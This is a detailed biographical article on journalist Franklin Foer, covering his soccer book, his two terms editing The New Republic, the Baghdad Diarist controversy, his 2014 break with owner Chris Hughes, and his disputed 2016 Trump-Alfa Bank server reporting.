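# Franklin Foer: Magazine Editor, Author and Critic of Technology Companies

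## How did Foer become editor of The New Republic, and what did he do in his first term?

Franklin Foer (born 1974) is an American journalist who edited The New Republic from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2012 to 2014, and who now writes for The Atlantic. Much of his career has centered on how to pay for serious magazine writing after readers and advertisers moved online. He clashed over this with an owner whose money came from Facebook, and has since become a well-known critic of the large technology companies.

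The New Republic is an opinion magazine with a small circulation that publishes political argument and cultural criticism. Such magazines usually survive because a wealthy owner covers their losses. Herbert Croly, Walter Lippmann and Walter Weyl founded The New Republic in 1914 with an heiress's money. Its readers were few but influential, and in the 1980s a messenger took twenty copies to the Reagan White House every Thursday. In *The Fixer* (2007), Tim Warren's profile of Foer for Columbia University's alumni magazine, the former editor Hendrik Hertzberg said that The New Republic, as a business, had been "an almost constant failure since 1914". Martin Peretz, a Harvard lecturer, bought the magazine in 1974 and was its editor in chief throughout Foer's first term, while an editor under him ran it from day to day.

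### From Columbia to the magazine

Foer grew up reading The New Republic. His father, an antitrust lawyer in Washington (antitrust is the law against monopolies and the abuse of market power), handed him each issue after finishing it. At Columbia he studied history under Eric Foner, Barbara Fields and Alan Brinkley and meant to become a historian, but he changed his mind after talking with graduate students. He told Warren that too many of them were miserable and too many people were competing for too few good posts. He saw journalism as "the professorate by other means," a way to study what made him curious, write and argue, without having to attend faculty meetings.

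Foer graduated in 1996 and went to Slate, then a new online magazine. His editor there was Michael Kinsley, who had earlier run The New Republic. Foer stayed two years and wrote about questions like the difference between a nerd and a nebbish. He credits Kinsley with teaching him to think analytically and to question the obvious reading, and says he never met anyone better at picking an argument apart. He also covered Congress for U.S. News & World Report, and by the early 2000s he was writing for The New Republic.

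Foer's published biographies do not establish when he started or stopped working for New York magazine. New America, a think tank that later gave him a fellowship, lists him as a former staff writer at the magazine but gives no years. The biographical note to McLeary's *Franklin Foer on the Blogosphere's War on the Media* (2006), an interview dated January 6 of that year, already includes New York among the places that had run his articles, so the work began before he became an editor.

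### The soccer book

Foer made his name with *How Soccer Explains the World: An Unlikely Theory of Globalization* (2004). He took leave from The New Republic and went from club to club in Europe and South America, watching matches and interviewing fans, players and officials. Warren says the trip lasted eight months; Joe Queenan, in a New York Times review quoted by the blog Power Line, says six. In WBUR's *Soccer Explains the World* (2004), Foer cheerfully admitted that he had thought of the project mostly as an excuse to travel and watch soccer.

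The book argues that global commerce has not dissolved local loyalties and hatreds. Soccer in 2004 was about as globalized as any business, with players, coaches, owners and broadcasts all crossing borders freely, so such an effect should have appeared there first. Foer expected to find big brands such as Manchester United and Real Madrid drawing fans away from their old clubs. Instead he found that the old allegiances were still strong, along with a good deal of bigotry and corruption, some of which benefited from the new money. He had already made the point early that year in *Soccer vs. McWorld* (2004), an article for Foreign Policy, writing that the game reveals more about the limits of globalization than about its possibilities. The last third of the book defends moderate nationalism as a protection against tribalism, with F.C. Barcelona as the model.

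The Glasgow chapter is typical of Foer's method. He moved between supporters of Celtic, the city's Catholic club, and Rangers, its Protestant one, asking why they still hated each other after discrimination in public life had ended. The New Republic's *Does Soccer Still Explain the World?* summarizes his explanation. After the oil shocks of 1973, American and Japanese firms took over steel mills and shipyards that had kept Catholics out of good jobs, and opened those jobs to everyone. Because commerce had ended the discrimination without a civil-rights movement, Glasgow never had to reckon with its prejudice, which persisted in the stadium. Foer thought that people also simply enjoyed it, and wrote of "a kind of pornographic pleasure".

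Reviewers much preferred the book's reporting to its theory. Time's *How Soccer Explains the World* (2004) praised the scenes from Glasgow and Belgrade but called the analysis of globalization weak. In Washington Monthly's *Kick Back* (2004), Benjamin Wallace-Wells admired the portrait of Arkan, the Serbian gangster who turned Red Star Belgrade's hooligans into death squads, but pointed out that Foer could have written all but one or two chapters twenty years earlier. He also doubted that the stadium represents the society around it, since Glasgow's most violent fans go to work on Monday and sort mail side by side. This second objection is more serious because it applies even if every fact in a chapter is right. In Reason's *Wide World of Sports*, Michael Young similarly complained that Foer blurred club and society, but judged that the book largely succeeded. The harshest review, PopMatters'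 *How Soccer Explains the World*, disputed Foer's death toll for English hooliganism in the 1980s and went on to distrust the rest of the book.

The book still became a bestseller and was translated into more than two dozen languages. A new edition came out for the 2026 World Cup, and in its preface Foer concedes that he did not foresee foreign governments owning English clubs. The 2026 reassessment in his old magazine credits him with the first popular, serious book on the sport by an American for Americans, but finds that his hopes for globalization were out of date even in 2004.

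### Taking over, and the relaunch of 2007

Peter Beinart gave up the editorship early in 2006 because he was losing some of his "fire in the belly for the job", according to a quotation in Adweek's *Three Offices Down The Hall*. Leon Wieseltier, who ran the magazine's literary pages, first suggested Foer as editor, and Peretz offered him the post. Foer was 31 and had the title of senior editor, but he had never edited anything, not even his middle-school newspaper. He told David Carr of the New York Times, in a report that National Review excerpted, that this was the magazine's "first bloodless transition in many years".

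The magazine was in poor shape when Foer took over. Its circulation had fallen from 101,000 in 2000 to about 60,000 in 2006. Warren attributes much of the loss to liberal readers angered by the magazine's support for the invasion of Iraq and its endorsement of Senator Joseph Lieberman for president in 2004. Carr reported that the magazine had also cut its own circulation and staff salaries after spending heavily on its website in 2002. Meanwhile, blogs were publishing free political argument every hour.

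Foer moved the magazine left. In his first issue, the magazine disowned and apologized for a famous 1994 article by Betsy McCaughey attacking the Clinton health plan. He told Warren that the magazine had renounced its support for the Iraq war before he arrived. That is only partly right, since the editors declared their deep regret for that support in a November 2006 editorial, eight months into his tenure. Peretz, a foreign-policy hawk, did not think the shift was necessary but let it happen, telling Warren, "He's the working editor."

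In February 2007 the Canadian media company CanWest completed its purchase of The New Republic. It expected a profit within three years, which was almost unheard of for an opinion magazine. In March the magazine relaunched, going from weekly to biweekly, with issues nearly twice as long and a design that borrowed from its look in the 1940s. Foer reasoned that a weekly that went to press on Thursday reached readers on Monday, after bloggers had exhausted the subject and everyone had moved on. He preferred to stop competing on speed and publish reported pieces that would stay relevant longer, including profiles of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, a look inside a Washington building full of lobbyists' offices, and a portrait of the Virginia suburb where the Republican elite lived.

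Soon after the relaunch, Foer said circulation was about 66,000, up roughly a tenth. The figure is his own and covers only a few months, so it is evidence only of a good start. CanWest did not own the magazine long enough to find out whether its target was realistic. By March 2009 the company was close to bankruptcy, and Peretz and a group of investors bought the magazine back.

### The Baghdad Diarist

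The worst episode of Foer's first term began four months after the relaunch. The magazine published three short first-person columns by Scott Thomas Beauchamp, an Army private in Iraq, under the pen name Scott Thomas. His friend Elspeth Reeve, a junior reporter and fact-checker at the magazine, had passed his writing to the editors. The first column, in February 2007, was about an Iraqi boy whose tongue insurgents had cut out, and readers across the political spectrum liked it. The second described stray dogs eating corpses. The third, "Shock Troops", in the issue of July 23, was about cruelty among the soldiers themselves. Beauchamp wrote that he and a friend had loudly mocked a woman with a scarred face in a base dining hall, that another soldier had paraded around with a piece of human skull on his head, and that the driver of a Bradley Fighting Vehicle, a tracked armored troop carrier,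 ran over dogs for fun.

The day after publication, Michael Goldfarb, a blogger for the conservative Weekly Standard, called Foer with doubts readers had sent him and soon asked soldiers and military bloggers to investigate. People at Forward Operating Base Falcon, where Foer had told Goldfarb the dining-hall scene took place, said they had never seen such a woman. Others said nobody could steer a Bradley well enough to hit a dog. William Kristol, the Standard's editor, accused the left of turning on the troops before these questions were answered.

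On July 26 Beauchamp gave up his pen name, and his officers took sworn statements from the platoon and confiscated his laptop. In his last messages to the editors he conceded that the woman had been in Kuwait, not Iraq. A week later The New Republic's *A Statement on Scott Thomas Beauchamp* corrected the location and reported that five other members of his company, none willing to be named, had corroborated the anecdotes. The editors presented the location as one inaccurate fact in an otherwise sound piece, but the error was more serious because the column was about what war does to a person's moral sense, and Beauchamp had not yet been to war when he was in Kuwait.

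The Army came to the opposite conclusion. Major John Cross, the investigating officer, wrote that Beauchamp had made up the dining-hall scene, that the bones he saw were animal bones, and that the story about the dogs was unfounded. Cross also wrote that Beauchamp admitted he had not personally seen anyone aim at a dog. The Weekly Standard's *Beauchamp Recants* (2007) cited a single unnamed military source who said Beauchamp had signed a statement calling all three columns exaggerations and falsehoods.

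Foer gave his side that December in The New Republic's *Fog of War*, a long account of four and a half months of re-reporting. According to Foer, Cross told the magazine in September that Beauchamp had never recanted, and admitted that he had not interviewed a substantial part of the platoon. Cross also agreed that there were bones near the outpost, though he guessed they were from animals, and that Bradleys hit dogs, though by accident.

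Beauchamp himself was little help. The Army kept him from talking to the magazine until September 6, when he took a call on speakerphone with his squad leader and a press officer in the room. He would not discuss his article, as The New Republic's *A Scott Beauchamp Update* later confirmed. Within a day he sent word through Reeve, by then his wife, that he stood by it. Some weeks later he repeated this to Foer on an unmonitored line and added that he had spoken under duress, according to a magazine statement quoted in CBS News' *Beauchamp Update*.

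Foer finally turned against the columns after a series of small failures. Beauchamp never delivered a promised page from the notebook in which the driver supposedly tallied his kills, or copies of his own sworn statements, which he had a right to obtain. The editors could not reach the driver, and the one soldier who claimed to have seen him hit dogs on purpose was a friend of Beauchamp's whom they now trusted less. When asked how he could have confused Kuwait with Iraq, Beauchamp called the detail "mundane". Foer found this unconvincing from a writer who had described the scene so vividly. He wrote that he could not be confident the events had happened exactly as Beauchamp told them, and concluded that "we cannot stand by these stories."

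Critics complained that Foer had not checked the piece well enough before publication and that he took months to concede. They were right about the checking, as Foer's own account shows. Before publication the editors sent the piece to a newspaper correspondent with long experience in Iraq, "to see if it all smelled right", as Foer told Goldfarb, who quoted the phrase against him in *Foer the Record*. The correspondent believed the story about the dogs but doubted the one about the woman, which later did not hold up. To settle the doubt, the magazine turned to Reeve, who was already married to the piece's author. She telephoned him, he shouted the question to a friend, and she heard the friend shout back that he remembered the woman. Foer called her role a clear conflict of interest and introduced new rules. The magazine's failures were harder to excuse because it had discovered in 1998 that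 Stephen Glass, one of its star writers, was inventing his stories.

Foer's delay in retracting the columns is easier to defend. The American Spectator's *Franklin Foer's Paranoia* accused him of "blame-shifting" for dwelling on the Army's conduct, and Bateman, an Army officer, recalled in *Oh, what a tangled web we weave…* (2007) that he had publicly doubted the columns months earlier. Foer answered that he owed something to a writer whom the Army had silenced, and that soldiers lying to protect a friend would hardly have volunteered the move to Kuwait, the fact that ruined his story. The American Prospect's *Beauchamp Retraction* sided with Foer, arguing that an early retraction would have protected the editor and sacrificed the writer, who still stood by his work while the Army blocked inquiries. In 2010 Foer was still angry, and complained that news organizations had fussed over possible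 embellishments while ignoring real war crimes in the same unit, whose first sergeant went to prison for murdering four Iraqis. Those crimes have no bearing on whether a soldier wore a skull or chased dogs, and nobody has proved or disproved either story.

### Resignation

Foer stepped down on December 8, 2010, and his executive editor, Richard Just, replaced him. In *Goodbye, Hello*, which paired Foer's farewell with Just's plans for the magazine, Foer said that his five years in the job had been eventful and "therefore, exhausting", and that he was itching to write again. He hoped the magazine's campaigning for health care reform had done some good. He mentioned money only in a joke about the menace of budgets.

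Foer gave a more pointed reason in *When Silicon Valley Took Over Journalism*, a September 2017 essay for The Atlantic. He recalled drifting from one ownership group to the next, each too poor or too doubtful to commit fully. "The unending search for patronage exhausted me," he wrote, "and in 2010, I resigned as editor." The changes of ownership between 2007 and 2009 support this account. It is also compatible with his earlier explanation that he wanted to get back to writing, since a departing editor whose magazine still needs investors has good reason not to dwell on its finances. But the essay is about a rich rescuer who failed him, and Foer may have emphasized the search for a patron partly because it introduces that story better than a wish to return to writing would.

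He stayed on as editor-at-large to cover politics and write a book on the birth of American liberalism. The book was due in 2013, according to Adweek's *The New Republic Appoints Richard Just As Editor*. By then he was editing the magazine again, for a new owner.

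## Why did Foer leave The New Republic in 2014?

Foer resigned on December 4, 2014, after learning that the magazine's owner, Chris Hughes, had hired someone to replace him. The two men had spent money freely for more than a year, then fell out over how to stop the losses. Hughes wanted to gain many more online readers quickly, and Foer did not want to run the kind of company Hughes had in mind.

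### A rich new owner

Hughes had roomed with Mark Zuckerberg at Harvard and helped him found Facebook, where he handled communications rather than programming. He made around $600 million from it, according to *Chris Hughes* (2014), a Washington Post profile. He bought a majority of The New Republic in March 2012, when he was 28. Richard Just, who had succeeded Foer as editor, had recruited Hughes because the investors who then owned the magazine were tired of its losses and threatening layoffs.

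Two months later Hughes dismissed Just and gave Foer his old job back. Alec MacGillis, one of the magazine's writers, told the Post that Hughes announced the change without saying Just's name. MacGillis called this "almost Stalinist" and thought it should have been more of a warning, but the staff put up with it at the time.

John Judis, a senior editor, used to ask each new owner whether the magazine could make a profit, and distrusted those who said yes. He recalled in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Republic* (2015) that Hughes passed this test by saying he only wanted to reduce the losses. Foer, however, writes in his 2017 essay *When Silicon Valley Took Over Journalism* that Hughes talked of making a profit but never sounded entirely sincere, and kept complaining that selling advertisements made him feel "seedy". Hughes soon said publicly that he hoped for a profit as early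 as 2015.

Meanwhile, Hughes rented expensive offices in Washington and New York, hired consultants and added about twenty people to the staff. The redesigned magazine of January 2013 was twice as thick as the old one and printed on heavy, glossy paper. Foer hired experienced, expensive writers and editors, and paid reporters well to travel the world. He concedes in the essay that he might have been more disciplined about "the checks we, I mean he, wrote". In a 2017 interview with Hope Reese of Nieman Lab, a site about the news business, he said that a magazine of that size needed to be "hugely disciplined" and that more restraint could have led to a different outcome.

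The spending did pay for a lot of long-form journalism. Julia Ioffe wrote about Vladimir Putin's Russia, Noam Scheiber profiled Elizabeth Warren as a possible rival to Hillary Clinton, and other writers could spend months on one article. Jason Zengerle, whom Hughes had lured back to the magazine, told the Post that until the last couple of months he "would have raved about him".

But The New Republic's subscriptions grew only slightly, and by early 2014 they had stalled. Hughes once showed the staff a ranking of magazines from "d" to "a", with opinion magazines such as The Nation and National Review at the bottom and The Atlantic, The New Yorker and New York at the top. He wanted The New Republic to move from "d" to "a". Judis dates his doubts about Hughes's business sense to this presentation. The magazines at the top each had several hundred thousand subscribers, while The New Republic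 had about 40,000. Two of them also served wealthy readers in one city, which made advertisements easier to sell, and The Atlantic's owner had built a conference and consulting business to offset its losses.

### The turn to traffic

Hughes now looked to the website for the missing income. More traffic would let the magazine charge more for advertisements, so he pressed Foer and the web editor, Michael Schaffer, for "snackable content", meaning quick pieces that people would click on and share. Earlier, when he and Foer rebuilt the website, they had agreed not to chase traffic. Judis had warned Hughes in 2012 that the magazine would have to give up print soon, and Hughes had answered that this was at least seven years away.

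He did know how to attract readers online. He had helped to fund Upworthy, a site that made obscure videos and graphics popular, largely by giving them new headlines. The staff wrote 25 headlines for every item, tested them all and picked the one that drew the most clicks. From the tests they also learned which patterns worked repeatedly, especially headlines that gave away just enough to make readers feel they were missing something. Jonah Peretti, the founder of BuzzFeed, described the spread of such items with a formula from epidemiology, R = ßz, which multiplies the number of people who see an item through one reader (z) by the chance that each of them passes it on (ß). If the result is above one, the audience keeps growing.

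Hughes added a data specialist to The New Republic's staff to improve its chances of producing hits. The specialist watched which topics were popular on Facebook and looked up what the public had wanted at the same time the year before. At one weekly meeting he pointed out that Super Bowl advertisements were big and asked what the magazine could make for the occasion. Foer recalls that the staff usually met such questions with hostile silence.

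Foer was hooked on Chartbeat, a service that shows editors how many people are reading each article in real time. He looked at it when he woke up, while he brushed his teeth, and while he was supposed to be editing. No number was high enough, so every article seemed to need a better headline, subject or even argument. He thinks this habit changes what editors assign. An editor who puts together a whole issue can include a report on child poverty that few people will read, because it is only one article among many. Once readers find each article separately through Facebook or Google, editors start to ask whether it will earn enough traffic to cover its cost, and they drop ideas they expect to "sink".

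By his own account, Foer disliked the tactics but "didn't strenuously resist them", partly because Hughes was still encouraging long articles. He also thought Hughes had a fair question when he asked whether The New Republic really thought it was better than Time and The Washington Post, which were chasing the same clicks.

Ioffe's experience complicates Foer's account. Politico's *After shake-up, New Republic staffers resign en masse* (2014) quoted a Facebook post in which she wrote that the deeply reported and carefully edited pieces often did best online. She also told NPR that the site's traffic had roughly doubled in a year. If she is right, the magazine could have gained readers without giving up long-form journalism, and the dispute was mostly about how fast Hughes wanted the audience to grow and what he was willing to cut.

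According to Foer, Hughes eventually told him that engineers and marketers would play a central part in editorial work, paid for from the budget for long-form journalism. Foer says Hughes added that they were now a technology company, and that he replied that he didn't sound qualified to run one. Hughes denies having said it. Foer places this conversation around the second anniversary of Hughes's ownership, in March 2014, and his own departure two months later, but he left in December, and early autumn fits the other accounts of the conversation better.

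### October 9 to December 4

In September 2014 Hughes hired Guy Vidra, a former general manager of Yahoo News, as the magazine's first chief executive. Judis says Foer opposed the appointment. Foer now had to report to Vidra as well as Hughes.

On October 9 the magazine published "Amazon Must Be Stopped", Foer's cover story calling the company a monopoly. On October 24 Vidra presented his plans to the staff. He listed the "core pillars" of the business on a whiteboard, including "metabolism" and "data-driven". He said he wanted to "break shit", but when someone asked what, he said he did not know yet. He called the magazine a "hundred-year-old startup" and himself a "wartime CEO", and promised every employee stock options.

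Foer left as soon as the meeting ended. Ioffe e-mailed Hughes to ask what Foer's role would be, and Hughes assured her that Foer's position was secure. Salon's *5 takeaways from the behind-the-scenes drama at The New Republic* (2014) took this exchange from "Inside the Collapse of The New Republic", Ryan Lizza's account in The New Yorker. Yet Judis says that Vidra had begun looking for a new editor before the meeting. If so, either Hughes misled Ioffe or he did not know about his chief executive's search.

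On October 27 Amazon's advertising agency canceled a campaign in The New Republic for Alpha House, an Amazon television show about politics, citing the cover story. Hughes forwarded the agency's e-mail to Foer, who sent it to Andrew Wylie, a literary agent, and Douglas Preston, who led a group of authors campaigning against Amazon's practices in the book trade. Foer wanted to make the cancellation public, but Hughes insisted that he keep it quiet. According to Lizza, whom Nguyen cites in *Chris Hughes Reportedly Freaked Out over Losing Amazon Ad Campaign*, Preston then passed the e-mail to a reporter without telling Foer, the reporter wrote to Hughes, and Hughes, who suspected Foer of the leak, sent him a message expressing disappointment. The reporter never published the story.

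The cancellation probably was not why Foer lost his job. If Judis is right, Vidra's search had already begun by then, and Hughes had been pressing for traffic since early in the year. But the quarrel made a bad relationship worse, and there was another about a large company that autumn. On the day Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, came out as gay, MacGillis proposed an article on how the company avoided taxes. Hughes rejected the idea as "tone deaf" and wrote that companies had a duty to their shareholders to plan their taxes.

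On November 19 the magazine celebrated its centenary with a black-tie gala in Washington, where Bill Clinton and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg spoke. Vidra introduced Foer as "Foyer", according to Politico's *Implosion of a Washington institution* (2014). Leon Wieseltier, still the literary editor, told the guests, "Welcome the future, but do not worship it." The legal scholar Tim Wu (2017) wrote in *Book Review* that East Coast intellectuals and the new Silicon Valley elite "officially broke up" that day.

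Two weeks later Foer heard that Gabriel Snyder, an editor at Bloomberg Media who had once run Gawker, was offering people jobs at The New Republic over lunch in New York. Foer says he heard this from a colleague, while Judis says Foer learned it from a gossip site. Foer asked Hughes, who confirmed that Snyder would replace him. On December 4 Foer told the staff in a memo, which Washingtonian quoted, that the owner's plans and "my own vision for TNR meaningfully diverge". Wieseltier left with him. The same day Vidra announced that Snyder would take over and that the magazine would cut its issues from twenty a year to ten, move its main office to New York and become a "vertically integrated digital media company".

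Foer resigned, although many accounts call his departure a firing. Washingtonian (2017), for example, says that he "was fired". Foer's own account is "Before Chris had the chance to fire me, I resigned", but Hughes had already given Foer's job to Snyder. Hughes did not deny this in *'New Republic' Owner Defends Strategy Shift That Led Many To Quit*, an NPR report by Folkenflik (2014). "We got scooped," he said, explaining that he would have preferred to talk to Foer in person instead of by telephone.

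### The walkout

That night some of the staff gathered at Foer's house for what one of Politico's sources called a funeral for the magazine. The resignations came the next morning. By Lizza's count, the magazine lost two-thirds of the people on its editorial masthead, including nine of its eleven active senior writers and 36 of its 38 contributing editors. Lizza was a friend of Foer's and had just resigned as a contributing editor, so he was not neutral, but he interviewed Hughes and worked from e-mails and recordings of meetings.

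Hughes said that "about a dozen" members of the editorial staff left. TheWrap's *New Republic Owner Chris Hughes Responds to Resigning Editors* counted between 40 and 50 people. Much of the difference comes from the contributing editors, who held a mostly honorary title and whose departure hurt the magazine's prestige more than its ability to get work done. Hughes's number is low even without them. Judis counts fifteen editors who quit on the first morning, and Uberti and Ip (2015), in *The New Republic, then and now*, put the eventual loss at 23 staff writers and editors. Too few people remained to produce the next issue to the usual standard, so the magazine canceled it and did not appear again until February.

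Judis says that most of his colleagues quit out of solidarity with Foer, but that he quit because he thought Hughes was giving up the magazine's political role to make it a profitable business. He had stayed when Hughes fired his friend Just. Ioffe denied that the staff feared the internet and said that many of them had even been willing to publish monthly.

### Hughes's defense and the skeptics

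Hughes replied within days, in an op-ed for The Washington Post and on NPR. He wrote that he had not bought The New Republic to be "the conservator of a small print magazine", and that only a sustainable business could keep its journalism alive. He rejected the idea of a clash between Silicon Valley and tradition, saying that he had never thought technological progress was good for everyone. He told NPR that more than half of the magazine's revenue now came from its digital side. He said the magazine had to reach beyond "a small, frankly, white, male elite" without having to become BuzzFeed, and he praised The Atlantic as an old title that had reinvented itself.

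In his interview with the Post, Hughes admitted that he should have communicated better with the staff but insisted that he still wanted the same kind of journalism, in more forms. Several former employees believed he had turned on them because his husband's campaign for Congress was failing that year. Hughes called this absurd and said the changes had begun long before the election.

Hughes and Foer give conflicting accounts of whether Hughes ever called the magazine a technology company. Hughes had told The New York Times in November that he no longer called it a magazine at all, but "a digital media company". The difference between the two phrases matters less because Vidra was by then describing the magazine as a startup and promising stock options. Hughes is more persuasive about money, since the losses were real and Foer admits that he helped to increase them. Hiring a new editor without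 telling Foer is harder to defend, especially after assuring a worried employee that Foer's job was safe.

Some outsiders thought the mourning was excessive. Ezra Klein, the editor of Vox, argued that much of the backlash was about loyalty to Foer, since nobody yet knew what Snyder would do with the magazine. The political theorist Corey Robin (2014), in *The real problem with The New Republic*, wrote that the magazine had lacked energy and any real project for three decades. Reason's *History Repeats Itself at The New Republic* pointed out that much of the staff had also left or lost their jobs after Peretz became the owner. That comparison counters the claim that a hundred-year tradition had died, but it does not make the new plan any better. The Nation's *Why It's Wrong to Gloat Over The New Republic's Demise* responded to the critics that the magazine, despite its flaws, was one of the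 few remaining journals of serious debate.

Others pointed to the magazine's record on race. In 1994 it had published an extract from The Bell Curve, a book that suggested genes might partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups. Foer was a student then, but he was responsible for the magazine's staff in 2014. Uberti and Ip found no members of racial or ethnic minorities among its 35 full-time writers and editors, as HuffPost reported. Two months into Snyder's tenure, five of the 21 were from minorities. The share of women had also risen, from 13 of 35 to 10 of 21.

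### What became of the magazine and its owner

Snyder rebuilt the staff, but in November 2015 the website had 2.3 million visitors, less than half its traffic before the resignations, according to Nieman Lab. Hughes put the magazine up for sale in January 2016, after spending more than $20 million on it. Fortune (2016) noted that some owners spend far more than that on their publications, and suggested that Hughes had damaged the magazine by fighting with its staff. Win McCormack, an Oregon publisher, bought The New Republic in February.

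Foer told Reese that the magazine had been on a decent course "before Chris panicked", and that with more time it could have reduced its losses to a reasonable level. He pointed to the patience of David Bradley, who owned The Atlantic for about eleven years before it made a profit. But Bradley had other businesses to help him, as Judis observed, and The New Republic had nothing similar. With a more patient owner, it might have lost less money, but a profit seems much less likely.

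In a May 2019 essay for The New York Times, Hughes called on the government to break up Facebook, the company that had made him rich. Foer had called for the breakup of Amazon in the cover story that lost Hughes an advertiser, as BuzzFeed News' *Bezos' Editors Say They Aren't Worried About Amazon Bullying* noted in 2014.

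## What has Foer reported since 2014, at Slate and The Atlantic?

After leaving The New Republic, Foer went back to reporting, mostly on national politics. He spent a year as a fellow at New America writing *World Without Mind* (2017), his book about technology companies. In 2016 he covered the presidential election for Slate, where he had started out twenty years earlier, and wrote repeatedly about Donald Trump's connections to Russia.

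Jeffrey Goldberg had been editor of The Atlantic for about a month when Trump won, and he set out to hire political writers quickly. HuffPost reported that he wanted "big heave magazine stories" from Foer and perhaps ideas for other people's articles. Adweek announced that Foer would start early in 2017 as a "feature and essay contributor". Aspen Ideas' *Frank Foer* lists two later titles, staff writer and national correspondent.

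Foer also edited two collections during his second term at The New Republic. He and his colleague Marc Tracy edited *Jewish Jocks* (2012), a book of essays on Jewish sports figures that won a National Jewish Book Award. *Insurrections of the Mind* (2014) collects writing from the magazine's first hundred years.

### The Trump server story

Foer's most disputed article since 2014 appeared in Slate on October 31, 2016, eight days before the election. *Was a Trump Server Communicating With Russia?* was about records from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. A mail server has to look up another server's numerical address before delivering a message to it. Specialists who hunt for malicious software keep logs of these lookups. A log shows which machine looked up which address, but it does not contain any messages or prove that anyone sent one.

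In late July a specialist who called himself Tea Leaves noticed that Alfa Bank in Moscow kept looking up a server registered to the Trump Organization. Just Security reports a total of 2,820 lookups between May and September. Two Alfa servers accounted for 87 percent of the lookups in the logs, and the Trump server seemed to refuse mail from nearly everyone else. The scientists told Foer that the pattern resembled a human conversation, beginning during New York office hours and continuing during Moscow office hours. Paul Vixie, who wrote central parts of the DNS code, compared the pattern to the way criminal syndicates communicate.

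The timing of the server's disappearance looked especially suspicious. A New York Times reporter asked Alfa Bank's Washington representative about the connection on September 21. Two days later, before the Times had contacted the campaign, the Trump address stopped working. A new name for the same server then appeared, and the first machine to look it up belonged to Alfa. Vixie reasoned that nobody could have found the new name by chance, so someone must have passed it on.

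Foer wrote that the logs were suggestive but not a smoking gun, mentioned stray spam and misdirected e-mail as possible causes, and printed denials from the bank and Trump's campaign. He also asked nine computer scientists whether anyone could have forged the logs, and they thought it nearly impossible. But genuine logs can have an innocent explanation, and he gave that possibility much less space. The Nation's *Ping!! How Those Trump/Russia Stories Got Shopped to the Media* reports that he dropped this caution on Twitter, where he announced that Trump "has a secret server". Hillary Clinton's campaign promoted the story the same night.

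Criticism came within a day. The Intercept's *Here's the Problem With the Story Connecting Russia to Donald Trump's Email* (2016) attacked the technical case, and The New Republic (2016), Foer's old magazine, was also skeptical. On November 2, Foer addressed the objections in Slate's *Trump's Server, Revisited* (2016). He agreed that the theory's weak point was Cendyn, a marketing company that ran the server and sent promotional e-mail for hotels. None of his experts had an explanation, supported by evidence, for why anyone would send secret messages to a bank through a vendor's machine when there were easier ways. He thought marketing e-mail was a more likely cause than spam. His first article had reported that the lookups peaked at election-related moments, but he acknowledged that the largest peak came in August, after both party conventions.

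Foer did not retract the story. He still found it odd that a marketing campaign would concentrate so heavily on one Russian bank and, to a small extent, a Michigan health care company. The denials also conflicted. Alfa blamed spam, while the Trump campaign said another Cendyn client had used the server to arrange meetings with the bank. A campaign spokeswoman had told him that nobody had used the server since 2010, yet reporters found Trump hotel promotions sent from it in 2015 and 2016. Eight of his nine experts stood by their analysis, and he could not reach the ninth. He wrote that he would have been remiss to withhold the data until after the election.

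### What investigators found

The FBI found insufficient evidence of a secret channel. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the election, told Congress that he believed the story was untrue. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021), did not find that the lookups reflected "substantive or covert communications" between the bank and Trump's company, but nobody has established what caused the lookups.

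Some of the skeptics' evidence is weak. Alfa hired the security firm Mandiant, which found no sign of a secret channel, but a 2017 FBI interview record shows that the bank kept its logs for only 24 hours and had no historical data for Mandiant to examine. The Washington Times offers a better explanation for the server's disappearance. It cites a text message that Peter Strzok, then an FBI agent, sent on September 23, the day the address stopped working. Strzok wrote that Cendyn had not realized it still hosted the Trump address. According to the newspaper, the address was gone once the FBI told the company. If that is right, a call from the FBI explains the timing, which Foer's sources took as a sign of a warning from Moscow.

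### Foer and Fusion GPS

Much of what is known about the story's origins comes from the prosecution of Michael Sussmann, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, which represented the Clinton campaign. Special counsel John Durham charged Sussmann with lying to the FBI by saying he was not acting for any client when he brought it the server allegations in September 2016. A jury acquitted him in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2023). The verdict concerned only that charge, and prosecutors did not accuse Foer of any crime.

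Perkins Coie had hired Fusion GPS, a research firm, to look into Trump. Laura Seago, a Fusion analyst, testified that she visited Foer at home that fall with Peter Fritsch, a partner at the firm, and another analyst, and that they talked about the allegations for perhaps an hour. She said they hoped he would publish an article, though she understood that he was already reporting on the subject (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Jury Trial*, 2022). In an e-mail quoted by The Nation, Foer told Fritsch that his editors were "very excited" and asked for help reaching the source.

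On October 30 Fritsch forwarded Foer a tweet claiming that the FBI's director had explosive information about Trump and Russia, and added "time to hurry". Foer replied with a draft and the message "Here's the first 2500 words", according to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael A. Sussmann* (2021). Slate published the article the next day. The indictment refers to Foer only as "Reporter-2", but he told Erik Wemple, The Washington Post's media critic, that he assumed he was that reporter.

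Foer told Wemple that he had sent one long technical section, about the scientists and their work, to someone he thought was knowledgeable, to see whether he "had the thrust right". In the same statement, which Fox News' *Media top headlines September 17* reprinted, he added that Fusion had not been much help. Reporters do check technical passages with experts, but 2,500 words was more than half of the finished article, and Fusion was a poor choice for a technical check. Seago, who described herself as the firm's most technically proficient employee, testified that she could not validate the DNS records.

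Vice later reported on court documents that appear to show Foer sending Fusion a complete draft of another article in June 2016, probably "Putin's Puppet", which Slate published that July. Foer did not respond to Vice's questions. A Slate spokesperson said the magazine followed the principle of not sharing drafts with the people and institutions it covers.

Foer did readers a greater disservice by leaving Fusion out of the article than by sharing the draft. He raised the possibility that the scientists had political motives and answered it by saying that many of those he interviewed were Republicans, but he did not mention that a firm working for Trump's opponents had briefed him. He may not have known exactly who was paying Fusion, since even Seago knew only that the clients were Democrats. Still, readers needed to know about the firm to judge the motives behind the story.

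The indictment also quotes doubts that people who worked on the data expressed in private. In August 2016 one university researcher warned the others that their claims would not survive public scrutiny and that their dislike of Trump might have given them "tunnel vision". Rodney Joffe, the technology executive who had brought the data to Sussmann, called the Trump address "a red herring". The indictment does not suggest that Foer knew about these e-mails, but they cast doubt on the experts' certainty, which had impressed him.

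### Investigations for The Atlantic

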